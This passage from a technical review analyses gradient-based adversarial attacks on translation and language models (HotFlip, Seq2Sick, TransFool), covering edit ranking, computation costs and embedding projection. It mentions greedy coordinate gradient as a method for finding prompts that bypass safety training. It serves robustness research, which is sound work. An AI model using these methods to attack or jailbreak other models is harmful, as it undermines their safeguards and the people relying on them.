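The estimate is a dot product, so it depends on the angle between the gradient and the change in embedding, and on the lengths of both. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* instead ranks replacements by the cosine similarity between $e_b - e_a$ and the gradient, which divides out both lengths. Michel and colleagues replace each number in the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1, and report that this improved their attacks.

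Adding a third candidate at $(1.04, -0.02)$, very close to the current word, shows how the scores differ:

| Candidate | Dot product | Cosine | Using the gradient's sign | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, (3, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.65 |
| Near, (1.5, 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.115 |
| Very near, (1.04, −0.02) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

None of the scores ranks the best word first. Cosine similarity avoids the distant word but ranks the very near one highest, because that word lies in exactly the direction of the gradient and the score ignores how small the change is. The dot product works here if the attacker first rules out distant words.

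Roth and colleagues recommend the dot product over cosine similarity because the size of the change matters as well as its direction. The argument is sound as long as the estimate is roughly right for a change of that size. Cosine similarity also can't tell the attacker which position matters most, because a word that hardly affects the translation can score as high as one that affects it greatly. This doesn't matter in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, where the attacker picks positions at random and uses the gradient only to choose among ten words that are likely there according to a language model.

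It is less clear why the sign should help. The fast gradient sign method for images uses it because shifting every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ gives the largest first-order increase in the loss. A text attacker must choose from a fixed list of embeddings, so that reasoning doesn't apply. Perhaps the sign helps because it stops a few very large gradient entries from dominating the score. But the attacker again loses information about which positions matter.

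### Several edits at once

Adding up the estimates for several edits introduces another error. For two edits with embedding changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ at different positions, the second-order expansion includes a term that belongs to neither edit alone:

$$\delta_1^{\top} H_{12}\, \delta_2$$

Here $H_{12}$ describes how the gradient at one position changes when the embedding at the other changes. Even if the attacker knew the exact effect of each edit on its own, adding those effects would leave out this interaction. Roth and colleagues make the same point when they note that gradient scores assume the loss is close to linear and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

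Two edits together can have a smaller or larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Changing the first letter of "witch" might add 2 to the loss because the model no longer recognises the word, and changing the last letter might do the same. The two estimates add up to 4, but the true total may be little more than 2 because either edit alone already makes the word unrecognisable. By contrast, in "The doctor lost her keys because she was tired", either pronoun may be enough for a Spanish translation to begin with "La doctora". Making one of them masculine might have almost no effect, while making both masculine changes the opening to "El doctor".

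An attacker can capture much of the interaction between edits by applying one edit and taking a new gradient before choosing the next, though this takes more passes through the model. *HotFlip* does this when it searches for a sequence of edits, but it ranks sequences by the sum of their estimates, so errors in the early estimates stay in the total. Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results in the translation attack by using the true loss of the sentence as edited so far and adding an estimate only for the next edit.

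### How much the gradient adds in translation

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on their German-to-English model. In each of about 1,100 test sentences, they applied each word's highest-estimate flip, then compared the sum of the estimates with the true increase in log-loss. The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The estimates also varied less than the true increases. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits.

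The correlation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it compares different sentences, whereas an attacker compares rival edits to the same sentence. Longer sentences have more words to flip and more output words to get wrong, so both totals tend to grow with length, which could produce some of the correlation by itself. The test also includes only the flips that looked best, so good edits with low estimates are left out. In one way the test is too harsh, because changing every word at once brings in all the interactions that the sum ignores. It is therefore hard to tell from a correlation of 0.61 how accurate a single choice would be.

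A comparison with random edits gives more direct evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word once, choosing the edits either from a single gradient or at random. The table gives the BLEU scores of the resulting English translations, where lower scores mean more damage. The gradient-based attack is listed first and the random one second.

| Edit | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
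| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insert | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Delete | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

Gradient-based edits did better than random ones in ten of the twelve comparisons, but often by very little. Averaged over the three languages, their advantage was 2.3 BLEU points for flips, 0.6 for insertions and 0.4 for deletions. Swaps showed no average advantage. In German and Czech, gradient-based swaps did worse than random ones by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to show that using the gradient made them worse.

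Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of options. With an alphabet of 100 characters, "witch" has 495 possible flips but only four swaps of neighbouring letters, so choosing well helps much more with flips. This can't be the whole explanation, because insertions offer even more options than flips, yet the gradient helped much less with them. Random insertions already did more damage than random flips, which left less room for improvement. The chain-of-flips estimate may also be too inaccurate to find the best insertions.

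The gradient's advantage over random edits is much larger than these small margins when the goal is harder, such as removing a particular word from the translation or making one appear in it. Most random edits miss such a target, so even a rough ranking of thousands of candidates greatly reduces the search.

### Measurements in larger models

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how well *HotFlip*'s gradient estimate ranks individual token swaps in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, such as one that responds to the words "bit" and "little". They used the estimate as it is used in greedy coordinate gradient, a 2023 method for finding prompts that bypass a language model's safety training.

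For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier searches and tried new edits. Half of the edits came from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, and half from tokens to which the language model assigned high probability. Among the top 1,024, a better rank hardly made an edit more likely to help, though the few very large improvements were concentrated near the top. Many of the useful edits from the language model's half had mediocre estimates, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had estimates among the worst in the whole vocabulary.

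The gradient can separate promising tokens from the rest, but is much less useful for ranking the promising ones. The nearly flat distribution covers only tokens that had already been shortlisted. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among those with good estimates. Translation may also be an easier case, because almost any change to a source sentence has some effect on the translation loss, whereas a feature can respond to a single token and ignore everything else.

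Studies of attribution patching also measure the error of this approximation. They mostly replace activations deeper in the network, but the approximation has the same form, because replacing a token is the same operation as replacing the embedding at its position. Zhang and Wang tested models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects, with no obvious relation to model size. The error for Llama-3.1-8B was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on a third, factual recall. Factual recall had the largest error in every model they tested on it and at least one other task.

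An estimate can be far off in size and still put the candidates in a useful order. On factual recall in Gemma 2 2B, the average error was 52%, but the Kendall correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model, the correlation was only 0.35. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a wider gap between two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.10 for $\pi_{0.5}$, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. An attacker therefore can't assume that a good ranking in one model will carry over to another.

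Nobody has found a single component that causes the errors in these estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers, didn't make the estimates more accurate in GPT-2 Small. Layer normalisation had seemed a likely cause because the scaling depends on the whole vector, which makes the network less linear. The test replaced the vectors that enter each layer, which earlier work had identified as a weak spot for attribution patching. Of these experiments, it is the closest to changing an input embedding.

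The errors seem to follow patterns. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error, and the components with large errors on one set of prompts also have large errors on another. The low estimates that Cardoso and colleagues found for useful punctuation tokens may be another such pattern. If a translation model's estimates are consistently too low for certain tokens, an attacker could measure the bias on a few sentences and correct for it on the rest.

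None of these experiments used an encoder-decoder translation model, so a test of rival edits within one source sentence is still missing. They do support using the gradient as a filter and making the final choice with an exact check. Wallace and colleagues did this in the attack that turned 100°F into 22°C, using the gradient to make a shortlist and then computing the true loss for each entry. Kalikman and colleagues rely on the ranking even less. They keep the 200 best-ranked combinations of position and token, sample positions in proportion to the size of the gradient, and then pick a replacement at random from the shortlist for that position. At each step, the method keeps the edited texts with the best exact scores, plus 15 chosen at random for variety.

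## How many passes through the model a search needs

Zou and colleagues do not set out their case against the cost of gradient search in one place, but its steps are easy to collect from their paper:

1. The number of possible edits is enormous.
2. The attacker needs a gradient for every modified sentence.
3. Gradients take a lot of time or memory, especially in recurrent models.
4. Gradient search is therefore a poor choice for complex models, and for producing adversarial examples in bulk.

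The number of passes depends on what "every modified sentence" means. If it means every sentence the attacker considers, the search needs too many passes to be practical. If it means only the sentences the attacker keeps and goes on editing, there may be just two or three.

### One gradient ranks all the single edits

A source sentence of 20 tokens has about 600,000 possible single-token replacements if the vocabulary contains 30,000 tokens. Zou and colleagues describe gradient search with a formula that picks the replacement with the highest adversarial loss. Taken literally, the formula requires a forward pass on every edited sentence. If the attacker also ran a backward pass on each one, and a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, changing a single token would take the equivalent of about 1.8 million forward passes.

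The attacks that Zou and colleagues criticise use the first-order estimate, which needs only one forward pass and one backward pass on the current sentence to score every replacement. Ebrahimi and colleagues point this out for character flips in the paper whose search Zou and colleagues call brute force. Together, the two passes take about as much computation as three forward passes.

The attacker then multiplies the gradients by the embedding table. With 512 numbers per embedding, this takes 20 × 30,000 × 512, or about 307 million, multiplications, as many as the model uses to compute the logits for twenty output tokens. The result is a table of 600,000 estimates that fills 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. Michel and colleagues also call this search "brute-force", but they mean looking through the table for the highest number.

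Without a backward pass, an attacker could estimate the derivatives by finite differences, which means changing one input number slightly, running the model again to see how the loss changes, and repeating this for every other number. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the total as $P+1$ forward passes for $P$ numbers, whereas one forward and one backward pass give all the derivatives. The textbook is discussing a network's weights, but the same is true of its inputs. For the 600,000 entries in the table of zeros and ones, finite differences would take 600,001 forward passes.

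Roth and colleagues describe a milder version of the same trade-off. Some attackers look for the most influential words by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the model. For 20 tokens, this takes 21 forward passes, including one for the original sentence. Ranking positions by the size of their gradients gives similar results with one forward and one backward pass. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison by Yoo and colleagues in which the gradient method did about as well with less computation.

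Running the model on each shortlisted edit takes more passes. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, compute the true loss for the 50 best-ranked tokens at every position. In the 20-token example, that takes 1,000 forward passes for each edit. They found it critical to check many tokens per position, at least ten or so.

| What the attacker computes to choose one edit | Equivalent in forward passes |
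|---|---|
| Estimates for all 600,000 edits, from one gradient | about 3 |
| The estimates, plus the true loss of the best 10 tokens at each position | about 200 |
| The estimates, plus the true loss of the best 50 tokens at each position | about 1,000 |
| The true loss of every edit | 600,000 |
| A gradient for every edit | 1,800,000 |

With 50 candidate tokens per position, the gradient accounts for about 0.3% of the computation. The rest is forward passes, which any search needs if it tests candidates by running the model. These passes don't depend on each other's results, so a graphics processor can speed them up by running many at once.

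Attackers can reduce the number of checks in several ways. According to Roth and colleagues, the method of Wallace and colleagues uses one shortlist for the whole sentence, which would take 50 forward passes instead of 1,000. According to Kalikman and colleagues, greedy coordinate gradient makes a shortlist for every position but tests only a random sample of the listed swaps. HotFlip+, which *White-to-Black* (2019) uses to attack a toxicity classifier, keeps three edited sentences at a time and runs the classifier only on flips whose first-order estimate is good enough to compete with the sentences already kept. These checks still make it slower than the original *HotFlip*.

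The attacker can also start with fewer candidates, since the number of possible edits is enormous only if any token may replace any other. If each token may change only into one of its ten nearest neighbours, as in one of Michel and colleagues' attacks, the example has 200 possible edits, and an attacker could test them all with 200 forward passes and no gradient. The gradient would still save most of that work, but the search would be practical without it.

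### What a backward pass costs

A backward pass is usually counted as two forward passes, a figure that comes from training. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* gives a typical ratio of 2:1 for backward to forward arithmetic operations, with a range from 1:1 to 3:1. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input by its weights. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size, one for the gradient with respect to the weights and one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the previous layer uses to compute its own gradients.

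An attacker doesn't need the gradients with respect to the weights. If every multiplication involved weights, skipping those gradients would make the backward pass take about as much computation as the forward pass. But attention multiplies vectors that both depend on the sentence, so the backward pass needs both gradients there. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) makes this calculation for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms, where the derivatives with respect to the atoms' positions give the forces. It estimates that a transformer's backward pass takes between one and two times the computation of the forward pass. Counting the backward pass as two forward passes therefore slightly overstates the computation a gradient attack needs, provided that the attacker turns off the gradients for the weights.

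A more complex architecture doesn't much change how the compute for a gradient compares with that for a forward pass. According to *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023), the forward and backward passes together take at most a small constant multiple of the compute for the forward pass alone, and researchers generally take the constant to be three for modern networks. If a model takes ten times as much compute to run, its gradient also takes about ten times as much, but so does every query that a gradient-free attacker makes.

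The same reasoning applies to the recurrent models that Zou and colleagues single out. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time, and the backward pass goes through those steps in reverse. This makes gradients slow to compute, but the forward pass is slow for the same reason. Slow gradients are a stronger objection when the alternative doesn't run the translation model at all.

Memory is a more serious concern. A program that runs only a forward pass can discard each layer's results, known as activations, once later layers no longer need them, but it must keep them if a backward pass will follow. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes that the memory needed to store them grows with the network's depth, its width and the number of sentences in a batch. An attacker with little memory must therefore process fewer sentences at a time, which leaves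 some of the graphics processor's capacity idle.

The attacker can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them when the backward pass reaches them. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) mentions the extra time this takes as a reason the ratio can exceed two in practice. Recalculating everything once adds about one forward pass, so a gradient would take the equivalent of four forward passes instead of three.

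### When gradients multiply

The number of possible edited sentences grows rapidly with the number of edits. An attacker who replaces four tokens in a 20-token sentence can choose from 4,845 sets of positions. With 30,000 candidate tokens for each position, that makes about 4 × 10²¹ edited sentences. This is too many to search exhaustively, with or without gradients, so attackers use shortcuts.

In a one-shot attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute one gradient, pick the best edit for each word independently and make all the edits at once, so twenty edits take no more passes through the model than one. Michel and colleagues use a similar shortcut when they need examples quickly during training, and take the three best replacements from a single gradient.

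A greedy search makes the best edit it can find, computes a new gradient for the edited sentence, and repeats. A search that makes $r$ edits therefore needs $r$ forward and $r$ backward passes. It can't run the passes for different edits in parallel, because each new gradient depends on the sentence produced by the previous edit.

Beam search keeps the $b$ most promising edited sentences at every step and needs a new gradient for each. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that a search of $r$ steps takes on the order of $b \cdot r$ forward passes and as many backward passes. The true loss they use in ranking the sentences needs no extra passes, because the forward pass before each backward pass already computes it.

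The table below gives the number of passes through the model for four edits to the 20-token sentence with a beam width of five. The last two rows include the check of 50 tokens per position.

| Search | Gradients | Equivalent in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 3 |
| Greedy | 4 | 12 |
| Beam search | at most 20 | at most 60 |
| Greedy, with checks | 4 | about 4,000 |
| Beam search, with checks | at most 20 | at most about 20,000 |

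Zou and colleagues are right that the attacker needs new gradients as the sentence changes. How often the attacker must compute them depends on how many edits they make and how many alternatives they keep, not on the size of the vocabulary.

Longer texts take more computation to attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 20% of a text's characters, and use a beam width of five for their hardest goal. With these settings, attacking a 100-character sentence can take up to 20 edits and 100 gradients, which require as much computation as 300 forward passes. Doubling the text's length doubles both the number of edits allowed and the amount of text processed in each pass, so the maximum computation at least quadruples. Successful attacks often stop well before this limit.

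The right amount of search depends on the goal. Ebrahimi and colleagues use one-shot attacks for general damage, greedy search to remove a word from the translation, and beam search to insert a chosen word, which is the most difficult. Michel and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both use greedy search. To support the view that it is a good enough approximation, both cite Ebrahimi and colleagues, who use it for only one of these goals.

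Roth and colleagues report that beam search also did well in tests by Yoo and colleagues, with a high success rate and relatively few queries on short documents. Particle swarm optimisation, a gradient-free method in which a group of candidate texts moves towards the best solutions found so far, reliably found good attacks but needed many more queries.

### Checking the translation

Counting passes leaves out the decoding needed to check whether an attack has worked. Under teacher forcing, a Transformer can process every position of the output in parallel, but to check an attack, the attacker has to decode a real translation one token at a time. A 20-token translation takes 20 runs of the decoder, one after another. If the system under attack uses beam search with a width of four, each run also has to process four partial translations.

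Decoding may not take much more arithmetic than an ordinary forward pass, at least with greedy decoding, because the program can save most of the results for earlier tokens. But it is slower because each token has to wait for the previous one. An attacker who decoded all 1,000 shortlisted edits would spend far longer than one who compared their losses under teacher forcing and decoded only the best one.

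*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) runs these checks rarely. The attack takes up to 500 small gradient steps through embedding space per input sentence, and most are too small to change any of the nearest real tokens. It decodes only when a step leads to a sentence that the search hasn't produced before, which happened an average of 27 times per input sentence.

### Queries compared with random edits

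Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the number of queries needed to remove a word from the translation by their greedy search and by an attacker who makes random character edits. The table lists the gradient-based attack first and the random one second. The last column applies the rule of three forward passes per gradient to the gradient-based attack, assuming that each of its queries includes one backward pass.

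| Source language | Characters changed | Queries | Gradient attack in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 / 7.7 | 2,300 / 8,900 | 6,900 |
| German | 1.9 / 6.5 | 1,900 / 7,800 | 5,700 |
| Czech | 1.5 / 5.3 | 1,200 / 6,100 | 3,600 |

The query counts are almost certainly totals for each test set of about 1,100 sentences, since an attacker who changes two characters one at a time would not need 2,300 queries for a single sentence. For French, that is about two queries per sentence with gradients and eight without.

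The gradient-based attack needed about a quarter as many queries as the random attack on French and German, and a fifth as many on Czech. Its total computation, as counted in the last column, was between 59% and 78% of the random attack's. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the two attacks' running times as comparable, because the gradient-based attack also has to run the backward passes and sort the estimates. So the gradient-based attack saved little or no time, but it achieved the goal with a quarter to a third as many changed characters.

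Random editing is a weak baseline, and this goal needs few edits, but the result does show that a gradient search doesn't have to be slow. If the search had needed a separate gradient for every possible character change, it would have been much slower than random editing.

### Seconds per sentence

Sadrizadeh and colleagues timed three white-box attacks on an English-to-French Marian model, a compact public Transformer, using an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. The nearest-neighbour attack is Michel and colleagues' method, and *Seq2Sick* is Cheng and colleagues' method, which Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted for untargeted attacks. An attack succeeded if it cut the translation's BLEU score by more than half. The times must be for one sentence each, because no method of this kind could attack a whole test set in 1.45 seconds. Dividing each time by the attack's success rate gives a rough time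 per successful example.

| Attack | Seconds | Success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1.45 | 36.5% | 4.0 |
| TransFool | 26.45 | 69.4% | 38 |
| *Seq2Sick* | 38.85 | 27.0% | 144 |

The slowest of the three gradient-based attacks takes 27 times as long as the fastest. The nearest-neighbour attack needs few gradients because each one ranks all the possible replacements. The other two move through embedding space in small steps and need a new gradient at each one. At its limit of 500 steps, TransFool needs the equivalent of 1,500 forward passes through the translation model. It also has to compute gradients through a language model that keeps the text fluent.

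As Sadrizadeh and colleagues point out, the faster attack, nearest neighbours, is also less effective. It succeeds about half as often as TransFool but takes one eighteenth of the time, so an attacker who only wanted many bad translations would do better with it. TransFool's extra time improves the edited sentences. TransFool changed 14% of the tokens, compared with 19% for nearest neighbours, and its sentences had a perplexity of 182 instead of 390. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower value suggests more natural wording.

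In another experiment, Sadrizadeh and colleagues treated a larger model, mBART50, as a black box. They took gradients from the Marian model, which they had full access to, and used mBART50 only to check the translations. They compared TransFool with WSLS, an attack by Zhang and colleagues (2021) that replaces words without using gradients. For English to French, TransFool took 43.36 seconds and WSLS took 1,904.98 seconds (nearly 32 minutes).

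| Translation from English to | Queries, TransFool / WSLS | Success rate, TransFool / WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| French | 27 / 1,423 | 70% / 56% |
| German | 23 / 1,262 | 67% / 44% |
| Chinese | 36 / 1,782 | 63% / 40% |

The query counts favour TransFool because they leave out its passes through the Marian model. The running time includes those passes, and TransFool was still 44 times as fast as WSLS. With a gradient, the attacker can discard most edits without translating them. WSLS has to learn about the model from its translations, and each one takes time.

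### The timing test by Zou and colleagues

Zou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They generated adversarial examples for the same 800 inputs to a Chinese-to-English model with gradient search and with their trained attacker, using one NVIDIA 1080 graphics card and limiting memory to 2.5 gigabytes. The trained attacker was much faster.

The gradient search that Zou and colleagues timed ranks replacements by their dot product with the gradient, as Michel and colleagues do, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for every possible edit. It also edits only a sample of the positions, and each token has at most 12 possible replacements. If the attacker edits 20% of a 20-token sentence, there are four positions and at most 48 candidates. Zou and colleagues don't specify how often they recomputed the gradient or whether they ran the model on each candidate. Computing a new gradient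 after each of the four edits would take the equivalent of 12 forward passes, and testing all 48 candidates would take 48 more. Even computing a gradient for every candidate would take the equivalent of only 144 forward passes.

Their trained attacker was faster because it doesn't run the translation model when it edits a sentence, whereas a gradient search must run it at least once. The attacker reads the source text and decides at each position whether to replace the token. Both methods did almost the same damage to the subword Transformer for this language pair, so weaker attacks don't explain the difference in speed. Gradient search on a fifth of the tokens lowered BLEU from 44.06 to 35.52, and the trained attacker lowered it to 35.48.

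The 2.5-gigabyte memory limit probably widened the gap, because gradient search has to store activations and so can process fewer sentences at once. The test is fair for someone with a small graphics card or a very large model, but its results reflect the memory limit as well as the amount of computation.

The test also measures only the time needed to generate the examples, not the roughly 30 hours spent training the attacker on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti. Training adds about 135 seconds for each of the 800 test inputs. This is longer than any of the white-box attacks took in Sadrizadeh and colleagues' comparison, although those ran on much faster hardware. But Zou and colleagues also generated examples from all 1.3 million sentence pairs in the training data, which brings the training time below a tenth of a second per pair.

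The timing results differ mainly because each compares gradient search with a different alternative. Gradient search takes about as long as random edits and is far faster than a black-box search that translates more than a thousand candidates. It is slower than a trained attacker that no longer needs the translation model, once that attacker has processed enough sentences to make up for its training time. Zou and colleagues therefore have a good argument for using a trained attacker to produce adversarial examples in bulk, but it depends on the number of sentences and the memory available. A researcher who wants to test a few hundred sentences has little reason to train an attacker first.

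An attacker can also use one gradient search for many sentences. Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of inputs to find one phrase that disrupts the translation of almost any sentence it follows. Each step needs a gradient for every sentence in the batch, but once the search is done, adding the phrase to another sentence takes no passes through the model. A reader will notice the phrase, though. One example is the German word "Siehe" seven times in a row at the end of an English sentence.

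## Optimising in embedding space and returning to words

In edit ranking, the attacker computes a gradient at a real sentence, swaps in a promising token and repeats the process from the new sentence. In embedding-space attacks, the attacker treats the embeddings as continuous values, much like pixels in attacks on images. The attacker adjusts the vectors at every position at once, then looks for tokens that match the result. This can change several words in a single step, and requirements such as fluency can be added as terms in the loss. However, almost no point in embedding space corresponds to a token, so converting the vectors back to text can undo the gains of the optimisation.

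### Seq2Sick

The simplest method is to optimise the vectors freely and replace each one with the nearest real embedding at the end. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 100 texts from Gigaword, a news collection used to train summarisers, which are encoder-decoder models like those for translation. They tried to force chosen keywords into the summaries, but all 100 attacks failed.

The optimised vectors were not real embeddings, and Cheng and colleagues explain that the nearest real embedding can be far away in a space with so many dimensions. One of their summarisers used 300-dimensional embeddings. If an optimised vector differs from a word's embedding by only 0.1 in each dimension, the distance between them is $0.1 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 1.7$. Even with tens of thousands of word embeddings, nearly all of such a space is empty.

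The gradient does not reveal this problem. Once every keyword's score exceeds its rivals' scores by the required margin, the hinge loss is flat, so a first-order estimate predicts that rounding will have no effect on the loss. That estimate is reliable only for tiny changes to the embeddings, and rounding can move the embedding at every position a long way.

*Seq2Sick* therefore returns to real words throughout the search. Let $e_i$ be the original embedding at position $i$, $\delta_i$ the change to it, and $W$ the set of all real embeddings. The attacker minimises

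$$L(e+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \lVert e_i + \delta_i - w \rVert$$

on the condition that every $e_i + \delta_i$ belongs to $W$. Here $L$ is one of the two hinge losses, for a non-overlapping output or for keywords.

The second term, a group lasso, keeps the number of changed words low. The more usual penalty adds up the squared lengths of the changes, which favours many small changes. Moving two words by 1 each gives a penalty of 2, while moving one word by 2 gives a penalty of 4. The group lasso adds up the lengths themselves, so the penalty is 2 in both cases. It also pushes short changes to zero, whereas a squared penalty only makes them shorter.

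The third term penalises vectors that stray from real embeddings, because the search often drifts into regions with few or no words. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient at every position.
2. Shorten every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount, or set it to zero if it is already shorter than that. With an amount of 0.1, a change of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and one of length 0.05 disappears.
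3. Move each vector against its gradient by a step of size $\eta$.
4. Replace each vector with the nearest embedding in $W$. This is the projection.

The third term seems to add nothing to this procedure. Step 4 leaves every vector exactly on a real embedding, so the penalty is zero when the attacker computes the next gradient.

The complete method worked far better on Gigaword than rounding at the end. It succeeded for 99.8% of texts when the goal was one keyword, 96.5% for two and 43.0% for three, although three keywords required changing nearly nine words in texts that averaged 30.

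### What a projection chooses

Projection turns out to be closely related to edit ranking. Take a word $a$ that the attack has not yet changed, with gradient $g$. After the gradient step its vector is at $e_a - \eta g$. For a candidate $b$, write $\delta = e_b - e_a$. The squared distance from the moved vector to the candidate is

$$\lVert \delta + \eta g \rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\eta\, g \cdot \delta + \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

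The last term is the same for every candidate. Dividing the rest by $2\eta$ shows that the nearest token is the one with the lowest value of

$$g \cdot \delta + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\eta}$$

The first part is the first-order estimate. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, as does the estimate's error. The projection is therefore less likely to choose distant words, whose estimates are least reliable, and the step size controls the strength of the penalty.

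In the earlier two-number example, the attacker wanted to raise the loss by replacing a word at (1, 0), where the gradient was (0.4, −0.2). The near word at (1.5, 0.1) raised the loss and the distant word at (3, 1) lowered it. A step of size 1 along the gradient leads to (1.4, −0.2), which is closest to the near word. A step of size 10 overshoots to (5, −2), which is closest to the distant word. A step of size 0.1 leads to (1.04, −0.02), which is still closest to the original word. Projection then undoes the step, and the search is stuck because the next gradient is the same.

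The projection also uses the same gradient to select the word at every position, so, like a one-shot attack, it doesn't account for interactions between the edits. The next iteration can correct for this because it starts from the new sentence.

The penalty on distance doesn't guarantee a sensible replacement. To get "police arrest" into a summary, *Seq2Sick* changed a text that began "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". Cheng and colleagues argue that their examples keep the original syntax, and cite perplexity as evidence. On one set of news texts, however, perplexity rose from 102 to 160 when the attack targeted one keyword and to 352 when it targeted two.

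### TransFool

Sadrizadeh and colleagues put much of the blame for such replacements on the embeddings. *Seq2Sick* looks for neighbours among the translation model's own embeddings, which they consider a poor guide to similarity of meaning. TransFool uses the embeddings of a language model, and minimises three terms:

$$L_{adv} + \alpha L_{sim} + \beta L_{LM}$$

$L_{adv}$ is the average log-probability of the reference translation's tokens, which the attacker wants to lower. $L_{LM}$ is the language model's average loss on the edited sentence, a rough measure of how unnatural it is. With $v_i$ and $v'_i$ for the language model's embeddings of the original and edited tokens at position $i$, the similarity term for a sentence of $k$ tokens is

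$$L_{sim} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v'_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert\, \lVert v'_i \rVert} \right)$$

Sadrizadeh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 and $\beta$ to 1.8.

The attacker has to compute all three terms from the same vectors. Sadrizadeh and colleagues took a GPT-2-style language model and replaced its embedding table with a linear layer that converts the translation model's embeddings into the language model's. They trained the layer and the language model together to predict the next token of Wikipedia text. The attacker can then calculate how changing a translation embedding affects similarity and fluency, and the backward pass runs through both models.

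Sadrizadeh and colleagues intend the similarity term to keep most words unchanged, as the group lasso does in *Seq2Sick*, but the term can't do this alone. For a small angle $\theta$, the cosine distance is about $\theta^2/2$, which is nearly flat around zero, so the term barely penalises small movements at every position. Most words stay unchanged mainly because of the projection. The gradient step moves every vector, but most don't move far enough to reach a new token, so the projection returns them to the original one.

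To project, TransFool passes each vector through the linear layer and picks the token with the highest cosine similarity in the language model's space. It keeps a list of the sentences it has produced and moves the vectors onto real tokens only when projection gives a new sentence, so that small steps can add up. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the current token at 0 and another at 1, and each step moves the vector by 0.2. If the attacker moved the vector onto a real token after every step, it would keep going back from 0.2 to 0. Under TransFool's rule, once the original sentence is on the list, the vector can continue to 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1.

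The search ends when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 iterations. Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared their attack with *Seq2Sick* and with kNN, the nearest-neighbour attack of Michel and colleagues, on the English-to-French Marian model. They scored the sentences after re-tokenisation. A sentence encoder measures similarity, where 1 means the same meaning. In the last three columns, the first number covers all sentences and the second covers only the successful attacks.

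| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Perplexity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.38% | 0.85 / 0.83 | 182 / 230 | 14% / 15% |
| kNN | 36.53% | 0.82 / 0.76 | 390 / 747 | 19% / 25% |
| *Seq2Sick* | 27.01% | 0.75 / 0.56 | 175 / 649 | 14% / 25% |

*Seq2Sick*'s text appears the most natural in averages over all sentences only because most of its attacks failed, and the failed attacks seem to have changed little. Its successful attacks changed a quarter of the tokens and lost much of the meaning, whereas TransFool's successful attacks look much like its failed ones.

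Measuring perplexity also gives TransFool an advantage, because its search lowers the loss of one GPT-2 model and the evaluation uses another. However, in a survey covering 90 sentences, human raters also found TransFool's sentences more fluent and closer in meaning to the originals than those of either rival. Its average fluency was 66 out of 100, so many sentences still read oddly.

A nearby token in the language model's embedding space may not be a synonym. In one example, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about a road experiment, and the French translation dropped the opening words, "The most eager is". The edited sentence is fluent English but has a different meaning.

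*Seq2Sick* was at a disadvantage in this test because Sadrizadeh and colleagues had to adapt it to an untargeted goal. Their keyword attack is a fairer comparison, since *Seq2Sick* was designed to insert keywords. That attack uses the same projection and the same rule against repeats, and restarts with a weaker similarity term if it fails. It put "guerre" (war) into 99% of French translations, compared with 87% for *Seq2Sick*, and "Krieg" into 84% of German ones, compared with 27%. When the keyword was the model's second-ranked word, the gap for French narrowed to 76% against 69%, and *Seq2Sick* preserved meaning slightly better.

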